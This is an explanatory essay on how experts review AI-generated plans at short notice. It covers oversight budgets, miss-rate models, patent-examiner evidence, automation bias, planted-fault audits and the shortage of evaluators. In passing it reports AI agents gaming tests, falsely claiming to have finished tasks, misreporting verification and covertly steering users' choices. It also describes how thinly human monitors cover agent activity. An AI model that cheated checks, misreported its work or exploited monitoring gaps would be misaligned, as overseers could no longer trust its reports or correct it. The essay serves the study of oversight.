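# Expert review of AI-generated plans at short notice

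## What it means for an expert to review an AI's plan

In expert review of an AI-generated plan, a qualified person checks the plan before anyone acts on it. AI systems can draft such plans in medicine, engineering and scientific research, often far faster than a specialist can judge them. Suppose a water company finds contamination in a reservoir at 9:00 a.m. By 9:04, an AI system has drafted a plan for rerouting the supply that specifies which valves to close, in what order, and which districts will have low pressure in the meantime. The crews need a decision by 11:00. Three engineers know the network well enough to judge the plan, but one is down a shaft at a burst main, another is halfway through a pressure test she cannot leave, and the third is giving evidence to the regulator.

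A *plan* is a set of steps that an AI system proposes and that people can still change or refuse before anyone carries them out. An *expert reviewer* is a person who knows the field well enough to find a serious fault in the plan without a hint about where it is. The *lead time* is the time between when reviewers receive the plan and when a decision on it is due, which for the water company is just under two hours. *Review depth* is how much working time experts spend on one plan and what they check in that time. Ten minutes might be enough to check the order of the valves, while an hour might allow a fresh calculation of the pressures.

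*Availability* is the probability that enough qualified reviewers can start within the lead time. If one engineer is enough, and each of the three has an independent one-in-five chance of getting free before eleven, availability is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This figure is probably too high, because one emergency tends to occupy several specialists at once. Availability also includes reviewers who can start but may not have time to finish, such as an engineer who gets free at ten to eleven and has only ten minutes for the review.

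*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that generative models build, defend and test, turns this last point into a requirement that the time allowed for a decision exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. Where it does not, the action should run within limits that people have set in advance rather than wait for an approval that can only be nominal. The paper also asks that the reviewer be able to do the task unaided, have the evidence and the machine's uncertainty available, stay in practice at finding faults, and have a tested power to halt the action. If an operator never overrides a machine with a known error rate, the paper takes this as a sign that no review is taking place.

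### Before the act and after it

An engineer reviewing a plan to move valves has to predict what the gauges will show. This is harder than checking the result afterward, when she can read the gauges and send samples to a laboratory, but rejecting a plan before anyone acts on it usually causes little disruption. A review that arrives after the decision to go ahead is too late to inform it, though a late check of the result can still limit the damage or prevent a repetition.

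*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its framework for human oversight. In real-time oversight, a person halts, changes or overrides a single output before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a particular patient. In systemic oversight, people review the record of many cases over days or weeks, and redesign or retrain the system to prevent future harm. Plan review is a form of real-time oversight, so it depends heavily on the time available to the overseer, which the framework lists as an organisational condition. The paper also warns of an illusion of control, where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

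An incident at OpenAI shows how different a prompt check can be from one made in advance. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recounts the incident from OpenAI's own disclosure. Automated monitoring flagged an AI agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes, a person began looking into it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The human response began quickly by most standards, but only after the agent had acted.

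Pistillo and colleagues also distinguish reviewing work from authorisation, which means approving a consequential go/no-go decision. One can happen without the other. They cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly instructed to favour. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, but the result is a reason not to count a signature as a review.

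### The problem of cost

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods of judging AI work well when human time or knowledge falls short. Definitions in the literature tend to emphasise one shortage or the other. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two of them. In 2016, Dario Amodei and co-authors described the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI. By 2022 the emphasis had moved to knowledge, and Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* described the problem as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

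Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (July 2024) that the emphasis on knowledge had gone too far. People who discuss scalable oversight tend to picture a very powerful AI whose actions have properties too subtle for humans to understand (Shlegeris, 2024). He accepted that this is part of the problem, but thought it more central that AI systems may take a great many actions, any one of which a person could eventually understand, when nobody has time to do that for all of them. In that situation, scalable oversight aims to get the same quality of judgement with much less human time.

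His argument rests on what he calls the per-action oversight budget. Anyone who runs an AI project has to decide how much human labour to spend on each action, and that amount determines how subtle a fault the overseers can find. Suppose an office has 60 expert hours a week and 600 plans to review, so each plan gets six minutes on average. A fault that takes an hour to find will get through nearly every time, even though the experts are capable of finding it. The office can divide its hours unevenly, but spending a full hour on one plan leaves no time for nine others. More generally, if the office splits *B* hours of expert time evenly among *N* plans, its experts will miss any fault that takes more than *B*/*N* hours to find.

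The argument also depends on a guess about which AI systems will be dangerous. Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that overseers would miss a dangerous action by such a system if they spent the whole project's budget on checking that one action, but very plausible that they would miss it if they spent only what they could sustain in practice. He offers no measurements to support these judgements.

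It helps that a reviewer doesn't need full mastery. In the discussion under the essay, a reader asked what it could mean to understand a single action, and a reply gave the example of a code change. The reviewer has to know what the change was for, some of the surrounding code, and the tests that the AI system added. If necessary, she can go through the record of the system's work. She has to be able to tell how good the change is and whether it does harm, but she doesn't have to know the best possible change.

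Shlegeris concedes that, at the extreme, "too expensive to check" and "impossible to check" amount to the same thing. Pistillo and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce its machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. They roughly estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through the text those agents generated, so a thousand readers would need about four years. A computer can check the finished proof without anyone reading all that text, but no such checker exists for most plans.

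Bodkin and colleagues reach much the same view from the practice of software development. They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human overseers long before experts can no longer understand it. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. This trend suggests thinner review but doesn't prove it, because comments per line are a rough measure and a reviewer may read a clean change carefully and have nothing to say about it.

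### Throughput and latency

Shlegeris thinks it useful to distinguish too little review from review that comes too late. *Throughput* is the number of plans that reviewers can handle in a period, and *latency* is the delay between submitting a plan and receiving the verdict. A panel that meets every Friday and reviews two hundred plans has high throughput, but its latency is too high for the water company when it needs a verdict on a Tuesday morning. An engineer who always answers her telephone has low latency but may review only five plans a day.

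Human reviewers at AI companies may get through very few records. Automated monitors at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from this that people review about 0.0001% of the activity, or less. If a single incident produced 5,000 flags, clearing them at the usual pace would take years (about two, at 50 a week), though they allow that staff could speed up in an emergency. The figures show that reviewers have little spare capacity, but not how many items needed an expert, since these are records of past work and most of it was presumably routine.

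According to Shlegeris, high latency does two kinds of harm. First, if agents have to wait for a verdict before taking a potentially catastrophic action, slow review makes them much less productive. Some evidence bears on the scale of this waiting, though it is easy to misread. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six times as many hours in total as employees did, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

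Pistillo and colleagues quote the same research as finding that Claude sessions are around 80% idle waiting for human input. In the *Fortune* report *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), however, 80% is the share of session *delays* that come from waiting on a human. If delays filled half of a session, for example, waiting on a human would take up 40% of it. Human input also includes instructions and answers to questions, as well as review. The figure therefore supports the general point that agents wait on people a great deal, but it does not measure how long review takes.

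The second harm is to online training, in which a model keeps learning from verdicts on its own recent output. Shlegeris says only that this works worse when verdicts are slow. The likely reason is that a late verdict applies to the output of an earlier version of the model.

A deadline creates a more basic problem, because the decision may go ahead without the expert's verdict. Reviewing more plans does not necessarily solve this, since the water company could double the number its Friday panel clears and still have nobody to ask at 9:04.

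### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for the shortfall as a whole. The paper is about AI companies that use AI to do their own research and development, but the terms apply here too. People have oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing outputs for errors. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the process needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, including expertise, labour and monitoring tools. The *oversight gap* is demand minus the oversight that people actually achieve.

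That subtraction does not include capacity, and the paper stresses that capacity does not turn into oversight by itself. An organisation may have the people and decline to use them, out of negligence or to save money. Short notice is another way to lose capacity. The water company employs three competent reviewers, but if none of them is free before eleven, it achieves no oversight. A headcount of experts therefore overstates how well an organisation can review urgent plans, and the number available in time is a more accurate measure.

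Automation can both narrow and widen the gap. More capable AI systems may make fewer errors than people, which lowers the demand for oversight, and they leave detailed logs that make their work easier to audit. They could also free experts to review by taking over routine tasks, though Chan and colleagues point out that a company might instead use the freed hours to build more powerful systems, which raises demand again. Automation can widen the gap because automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour, and faster progress can make each decision more consequential. Companies may also employ fewer human researchers, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge of a system that lets them spot an error. Which effects are larger is an empirical question, and the paper lists measurements that would help answer it. The most direct is the share of AI-generated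 outputs that turn out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight each received.

### Plans beyond checking

Even with enough time, experts may not always be able to settle whether an AI's plan is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises this doubt about using AI agents to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of that research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples are deciding what a laboratory test implies about a system's behaviour in the world, and combining many pieces of evidence whose errors are related in unknown ways.

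Adding reviewers would not help much with a flaw of this kind, because they would share it. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous ether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. There were plenty of expert physicists, and they had decades to think, but they went on believing in the ether until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to stop.

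They expect AI-generated work to be worse than human work in this respect. Training on human approval removes mistakes that people notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, such as giving a test for hidden goals a file name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. A reviewer could fix that in seconds but might never think to check for it. Humans may also be unable to follow some future arguments.

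Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, is more hopeful about part of the field. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating research that looks like ordinary experimental science. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, since people mainly have to judge it by thinking about it, and they disagree. He adds that reviewers of human work can usually also draw confidence from evidence that their colleague is honestly trying to get things right, which is harder to get with an AI system.

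This problem probably doesn't extend far beyond alignment research to something like a plan for moving valves, where the physics is familiar and the gauges soon show who was right. Even in research, Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. In their examples, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. A competent person with time to look can find such errors. Most present failures of review therefore seem better explained by the time and effort that checking takes than by errors being hard to recognize, though that could change as AI systems take on work with vaguer standards of success.

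Testing experts on work with known faults can show whether they need more time. Shlegeris called for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, for instance in auditing code for deliberately planted weaknesses. If experts find more of the known faults in a day than in an hour, and more again in a week, they lack time. If they stop finding more while faults remain, extra hours from similar experts won't help, and the plan needs a new kind of test or should be refused. This method requires somebody to know already where the faults are, so it cannot count those that no expert would recognise.

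## How much a reviewer catches in the time available

The number of faults an engineer finds in the water company's plan depends on how much time she has and how she uses it. A full review has roughly six steps, though she would probably go back and forth between them. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found something similar among software developers who supervise coding agents. The developers began overseeing the agents as early as configuration and planning, and they used a set of ad hoc practices that changed as they went.

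### The steps of a review

The engineer starts with the goal and the constraints. The company wants to keep contaminated water out of people's homes, but there may also be a hospital that cannot lose pressure and an old main that cannot take a sudden surge. If the AI system never received those constraints, it may have written a plan that would be excellent without them. She can't discover this from the plan alone, so she has to know the goal and constraints already, or ask.

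Then she checks the assumptions. The plan may depend on a certain valve still closing fully, or on the contamination not yet having passed the pumping station. Some evidence suggests that these early premises deserve a large share of a short review. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error that led to the failure occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision, and in 26% an agent made something up, such as a lookup that never took place. In 72% of runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one case, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

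These were records of agents at work rather than plans awaiting approval, and the researchers did not have people repeat the model's annotation. In the 88 runs where a human had already labelled the decisive mistake, the model placed the origin within one step of that label 59% of the time, and in most of the others it placed the origin earlier. That seems good enough to support the general advice to look at the premises first.

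The engineer also has to trace the steps that depend on each other. Closing one valve may be safe only if another is already open, and a gauge reading early in the plan may determine what the crew should do an hour later. Wang and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Each report looked reasonable on its own, and only a reader who traced them back to the misdirected question could see that no answer was coming.

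Omissions are harder to find because nothing on the page points to them. The plan may leave out a warning to dialysis patients, a step to flush the pipes afterward, or a way to undo the changes if a valve jams. To notice these gaps, the engineer needs her own idea of what a complete plan contains.

After that she picks the step whose failure would do the most harm and looks for ways it could fail, for instance by recalculating the pressure at the hospital with one pump not working. This can easily take longer than everything before it. Finally she approves the plan, refuses it, or approves it with changes. She should also write down what she did not check, because otherwise the crews will assume her approval covers the whole plan.

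### A curve for missed faults

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a simple formula for how review time reduces the chance of a missed error. It is part of a model of workplaces where people check drafts from AI systems:

p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here *r* is the time a reviewer spends on one draft, and *p(r)* is the probability that the draft still contains an undetected error afterward. For plans, *p(r)* is the *miss rate*, the share of all plans that still contain an undetected serious fault after review. Without review, the miss rate is *p0*, the share of plans that arrive with a serious fault. Longer review brings the miss rate closer to a floor, *p∞*, but never all the way to it, because this kind of review cannot find some faults. The reviewer's skill at verification is κ (kappa), and a higher κ means that she finds the findable faults sooner. The mathematical constant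 *e* is about 2.718.

As an invented example, suppose that 30% of plans arrive with a serious fault, that review can never get the miss rate below 5%, and that κ is 1 per hour. After one hour the miss rate is 0.05 + 0.25 × *e*⁻¹, or 14.2%.

| Review time per plan | Miss rate | Faulty plans caught, per 100 plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 26.2% | 3.8 |
| 30 minutes | 20.2% | 9.8 |
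| 1 hour | 14.2% | 15.8 |
| 1.5 hours | 10.6% | 19.4 |
| 1.8 hours | 9.1% | 20.9 |
| 3 hours | 6.2% | 23.8 |

The miss rate can make a review look better than it is, because it counts missed faulty plans as a share of all plans. After an hour the rate is 14.2%, but only 30 plans in 100 had a fault, so the reviewer has missed almost half of the faulty plans (47%). The table also shows diminishing returns. A reviewer catches about 6.5 faulty plans per 100 in the first 18 minutes, but about 1.4 in the 18 minutes between 1.5 and 1.8 hours. Doubling κ has the same effect as doubling the time, so a reviewer with κ = 2 reaches a miss rate of 8.4% in one hour, while one with κ = 1 needs two.

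Bartolucci and Vivo chose this form to capture three assumptions: that review reduces errors, that each extra unit of review helps less than the one before, and that some errors may survive any amount of review. The exact shape also implies that a reviewer starts finding faults at once and never tires, because she is as likely to find a given findable fault in the next minute as in any other.

The formula assumes that a reviewer starts catching faults quickly, which is doubtful because she first has to learn what the plan is for. If that takes ten minutes, a ten-minute review catches nothing. An office with 60 expert hours for 600 plans could spend six minutes on every plan or an hour on each of 60 plans. By the formula, the six-minute reviews would catch about 14 faulty plans and the hour-long reviews about 9. If every review begins with ten minutes of orientation, the six-minute reviews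 would catch none and the hour-long reviews would still catch about 8. Whether an organisation should review every plan briefly or a few thoroughly therefore depends on how much reviewers catch in the first few minutes, which someone would have to measure for the kind of plan in question.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The US Patent Office gives examiners fewer hours per application as they are promoted to higher pay grades, which makes it an unusually good test of what happens when experts have less time. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study how examiners' decisions change. Patent examination resembles plan review in that a qualified person must judge whether a document that looks complete has a disqualifying fault.

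Frakes and Wasserman's 2014 working paper lists the hours patent examiners were allotted per application. At GS-7, the lowest grade in the analysis, an examiner had 45.1 hours for an application in artificial intelligence and 19.7 hours for one in compound tools, one of the simplest fields. At GS-14, the allotments were 23.4 and 10.2 hours. Each promotion cut the allotment by about 10 to 15%.

Senior examiners may differ from junior ones in many ways, so Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same person at earlier grades, using over a million applications that the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promotion should not bring easier cases. Some pay rises come without a change in review time, which helps separate the effect of time from that of pay. Promotions do not always come after the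 same number of years of service, which helps separate the effect of time from that of experience.

When examiners' hours fell by roughly half, the grant rate rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications, particularly for obviousness. To reject an application for lack of novelty, an examiner needs one earlier document that covers the whole invention. Rejecting it as obvious takes longer because she usually has to find several documents that each cover a part and then explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

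If plan reviewers behave like patent examiners, the checks they drop first when time is short are probably looking for what is missing, tracing how several harmless-looking steps combine into a dangerous one, and doing a fresh calculation for the riskiest step. The first two need information from outside the plan or a long chain of reasoning, and a quick read for anything that looks wrong provides neither. Reviewers are more likely to keep the checks that need only the page in front of them, such as whether the valves are in a sensible order.

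A higher grant rate doesn't by itself show that examiners miss more flaws, since the additional patents might have been sound. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman checked whether the same inventors also obtained patents from the European and Japanese offices, which apply similar requirements but spend more on each application. After a promotion cut the time an examiner had for each application, the inventors whose patents she granted were less likely to succeed at those offices. This suggests that the extra patents were below average in quality.

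Frakes and Wasserman explain that promotions near the top of the scale also give examiners the authority to sign off on decisions without a senior colleague's review. Some of the rise in grants at those grades may therefore come from lighter supervision rather than from having less time for each application. Lower promotions do not add this authority, so the rise in grants there does not have this alternative explanation.

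The rules also affect whether a rushed reviewer is more likely to wrongly approve or wrongly reject. Patent law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner must grant the patent unless she can state a reason for rejection, and an approval needs almost no justification. Examiners therefore approve more applications when they are short of time. An engineer has the same incentive if she has to defend a refusal to her manager but can approve a plan with a signature.

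The pair later estimated that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019).

We can't estimate κ from these figures, because nobody knows how many of the applications deserved refusal, but κ = 1 per hour would be far too high for patents. At that rate an examiner would find practically everything findable within ten hours, and a cut from 45 hours to 23 would make no difference. κ would have to be nearer to 0.1 per hour to produce an effect of this size. A two-hour review may be thorough for a small change to a water network but superficial for a research proposal.

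### Checking a coding agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people with far less time and far less at stake. They asked 36 participants who knew at least basic Python to produce six short functions with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct for two of the functions. For two others, the code failed a set of automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. The last two had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

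Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed. Participants chose how long to spend, so these averages don't show how the success rate changes with review time. Someone who suspects a fault keeps looking, and someone who finds one needs time to repair it, so success may be a cause of the longer times as much as a result of them. Researchers would have to assign review times at random to separate the two effects.

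The study is more informative about where reviews go wrong. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them when totaling a member's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not show the fault, and a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge might not either. A test with one charge and an equal refund would show it at once, because the total should be zero.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have revealed the defect. They misread that evidence in five of the 35, recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four, and repaired it in the other 26. Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. Most failures therefore happened before there was any evidence to interpret, because participants had tested the wrong thing or had asked the agent to "check" its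 own work without saying what to check for. More time spent the same way would probably not have helped them much.

The second half of the experiment supports this reading. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. They were no more likely to make extra checks afterward (about 91% did in both halves), but they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Their checks appear to have been better targeted, and they recognised the defect more often when the evidence was there. Practice may account for part of the gain.

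Participants' confidence was almost useless for judging whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, at least when Dissanayake and colleagues compared ratings from the same person. The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking nearly a point higher, on average, for the one they caught. Visible activity could also be misleading. Participants spent more of their time not typing in successful attempts (62%) than in failed ones (about 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

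Success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure of 39% reflects this set of defects more than human ability. Participants could also run the code as often as they liked. The water company's engineer can't open the valves to see what happens, although a good simulation of the network would let her run similar tests.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to go along with a machine's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. It is closely related to complacency, where people check less and less because the machine is usually right. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular AI users before their experiment, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

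A single correct task may be enough to make reviewers less likely to fix the next defect. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and the researchers regard the result as suggestive.

If an AI system really has become more reliable, an organisation can reasonably spend less on reviewing its plans. But Naito (2026) notes in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that receive more AI-generated material than they can review, that people tend to miss rare errors disproportionately. Suppose an improved system produces serious faults in 5% of plans instead of 10%, and its reviewers, who now seldom see a fault, catch 20% of them instead of 60%. In both cases 4% of plans go ahead with an undetected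 fault, because the weaker review cancels out the improvement in the AI.

A reviewer can also lose her independence by reading the AI's reasoning too early. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The paper suggests that they had adopted the assistant's assumptions. It also cites experiments in which Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance by having people think more deliberately. It recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. The engineer could spend two minutes noting which valves she would close and what worries her most before opening the plan. It is unclear whether this would be worth two minutes of a ten-minute review.

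### Planted faults

The paperwork from a careless review can look the same as the paperwork from a careful one. The number of faults that reviewers report isn't enough to tell them apart, because it can fall either when the plans improve or when reviewers miss more. Naito shows this with simple arithmetic. If *V* is the number of items, *p* the share with an error and *d* the probability that a reviewer detects it, the organisation knows about *Vpd* errors and does not know about *Vp*(1 − *d*). Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans are faulty. If reviewers go from catching 80 of them to catching 40, the number of known faults halves, and a manager may conclude that the AI has improved.

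Comparing reviewers' rejection rate with the AI system's error rate in earlier tests can help show whether they are missing errors. The consultancy BCG gives the example of a system that is expected to be wrong 20% of the time but whose reviewers flag only 5% of its output. If the system is still wrong 20% of the time, the reviewers are missing at least three quarters of its errors. However, the comparison can't rule out that the system makes fewer errors in use than it did in testing.

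Planting faults in plans is a way to estimate how many real faults reviewers miss. Somebody who knows the field inserts a serious fault into a plan, sends that plan to reviewers along with ordinary plans, and records whether they catch the fault. Suppose a supervisor plants 10 faults over a month, and reviewers catch 8 of them and also report 12 real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, those 12 are about 80% of the real faults, so there were about 15 and reviewers missed about 3.

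The weak point is the assumption that planted and real faults are equally easy to find. The AI's own faults may be harder to spot, especially if training on human approval has removed the obvious ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this with the coincident-failure ratio ρ (rho), which is the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own faults divided by her miss rate on faults that somebody planted independently. If she misses 40% of the former and 20% of the latter, ρ is 2, and an estimate from planted faults alone would put her miss rate on real faults at half its true value. In the example above, the same ratio would mean that reviewers caught only 60% of the real faults, so there were about 20 of them and 8 went undetected. Calculating ρ, however, requires a more reliable way to establish which of the AI's plans were faulty, such as a much longer review by a second team.

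Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted faults has a catch rate of 80%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. An organisation with few reviewers may need months to learn much about any one of them, so it is probably better off pooling their results.

Planted faults may also help keep reviewers alert. BCG suggests telling reviewers when they have missed one and argues, without offering data, that such reminders are often enough to keep them careful. It warns that too many tests take up the time the AI was meant to save, while too few may have little effect. When plans are urgent, a planted fault also uses scarce reviewing time while a real plan may be waiting, and the supervisor must be certain of withdrawing the altered plan before a crew acts on it. Exercises outside real emergencies avoid both problems, but they must keep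 the real deadline, because a reviewer's catch rate without time pressure is a poor guide to what she would find in ten minutes.

### Do the results apply to leading specialists?

Skill made a clear difference in the coding experiment, where self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that knowledge of the subject matters more than familiarity with the tool. However, only seven programmers were advanced, and writing complex programs comfortably takes much less expertise than a leading specialist has. Such a specialist might have seen most of these defects in a minute or two.

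The patent study involved professionals, and it gives less reason for optimism. The examiners who granted more patents were the same people as before, and their added experience did not make up for the lost hours. Expertise also doesn't seem to protect people from automation bias. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites Parasuraman and Manzey as finding that it affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instruction do little to prevent it.

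On the other hand, complacency comes from routine, and a specialist who answers an emergency call about a contaminated reservoir is not doing routine work. Some participants in the coding experiment said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. It would be a mistake to apply the 39% figure to the specialist. None of these studies gave leading specialists a fixed, short time to find known faults in an AI's plan, so her catch rate is unknown.

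A leading specialist probably has a higher κ and a lower *p∞* than an ordinary engineer. If she comes from outside the company, she may also need longer to learn the goal and the constraints. Suppose she finds faults twice as fast as the local engineer but needs 20 minutes to learn these first, while the local engineer can start at once. If both have the same *p∞*, the local engineer catches more in any review shorter than 40 minutes.

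## Why specialists are hard to find at short notice, and what standby duty costs

An outside specialist can help the water company only if someone reaches her before eleven o'clock. The company might start with a list of 40 people who understand the hydraulics of large water networks. Perhaps 15 of them work for the firm that sold the AI system, or for a contractor who would profit from one version of the plan, which leaves 25. The maps of the network are confidential, because a saboteur could use them, and only 10 of the 25 already have permission to see them. Seven of those 10 don't take emergency calls, which leaves three outsiders. With the company's own three engineers, that makes six people, any of whom may be busy this morning.

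These numbers are invented, but each step has a counterpart in AI evaluation, where specialists test AI systems for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Evaluators mostly judge the systems themselves rather than individual plans, so we can learn from their field how expertise becomes scarce, but not how many plan reviewers there are.

### The right expertise

A reviewer often needs a combination of skills that few people have. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes this problem in tests of the company's safeguards against biological weapons. Most expert red teamers, who look for ways around a system's safeguards, don't know enough about biological risks to judge whether an answer is harmful, and most biologists have no experience exploiting weaknesses in AI models. OpenAI works with both groups and pairs them for its most sophisticated tests, so both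 members of a pair must be free at the same time.

A full audit of an AI model may need many more kinds of expert. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports on guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues. Their list of fields includes privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and they also want auditors to examine incentives inside the AI company.

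Some of the work requires less expertise. In Marketplace's *First stop on the road to regulating AI* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that plenty of AI safety jobs don't require a doctorate in computer science or mathematics, because testers mostly write their prompts in plain text. He was describing only part of the job, tricking a system into misbehaving. A layperson can see that a system has answered a question about pathogens when it should have refused, but probably can't tell whether the answer would work.

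### Conflicts of interest and access

Excluding people who work for the developer removes many of the best-informed candidates. In the opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that most researchers who could evaluate the most advanced systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. The PhD figure supports the claim about researchers but doesn't establish it, because the private sector is much larger than a few AI developers.

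People who leave a developer may still have a conflict of interest. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that assessors who come from AI companies may still own shares that they can't sell for some time. Others depend on one company for regular contracts, or may later take a job at a company they assessed. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators feel they must be careful what they say so that the companies will invite them back.

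How strict the water company should be about this depends on what it wants from the person. An employee of the AI vendor may know better than anyone how the system handles a faulty pressure reading, so the company could have him answer questions about that while somebody else rules on the plan.

A reviewer without a conflict of interest still needs to see the material. According to Hatheway, AI companies often deny full access to their models and training data to outside groups they have no relationship with. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluation. They suggested giving several outside groups the same access as a company's own safety staff.

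Employees who talk to outsiders may also be unsure what they can share. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. An organisation can't settle who may see what in the two hours before a decision, so it has to agree on this well in advance.

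### A small field and sudden demand

According to CNBC, independent evaluation was a relatively quiet part of the AI industry until about August 2026. Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking support from a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had quickly endorsed the idea. Executives of six technology companies had also signed a document at the White House that, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), includes a voluntary pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

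Specialists are very likely in short supply when so many large companies turn to so few small groups in the same season, but this demand doesn't show how many people are qualified. California may soon have something closer to a count, because Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September that creates a registry of evaluators.

Hiring more people would be of limited help because the methods they would learn are immature. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people haven't yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She said results vary more as evaluation moves from a single model to several agents working together.

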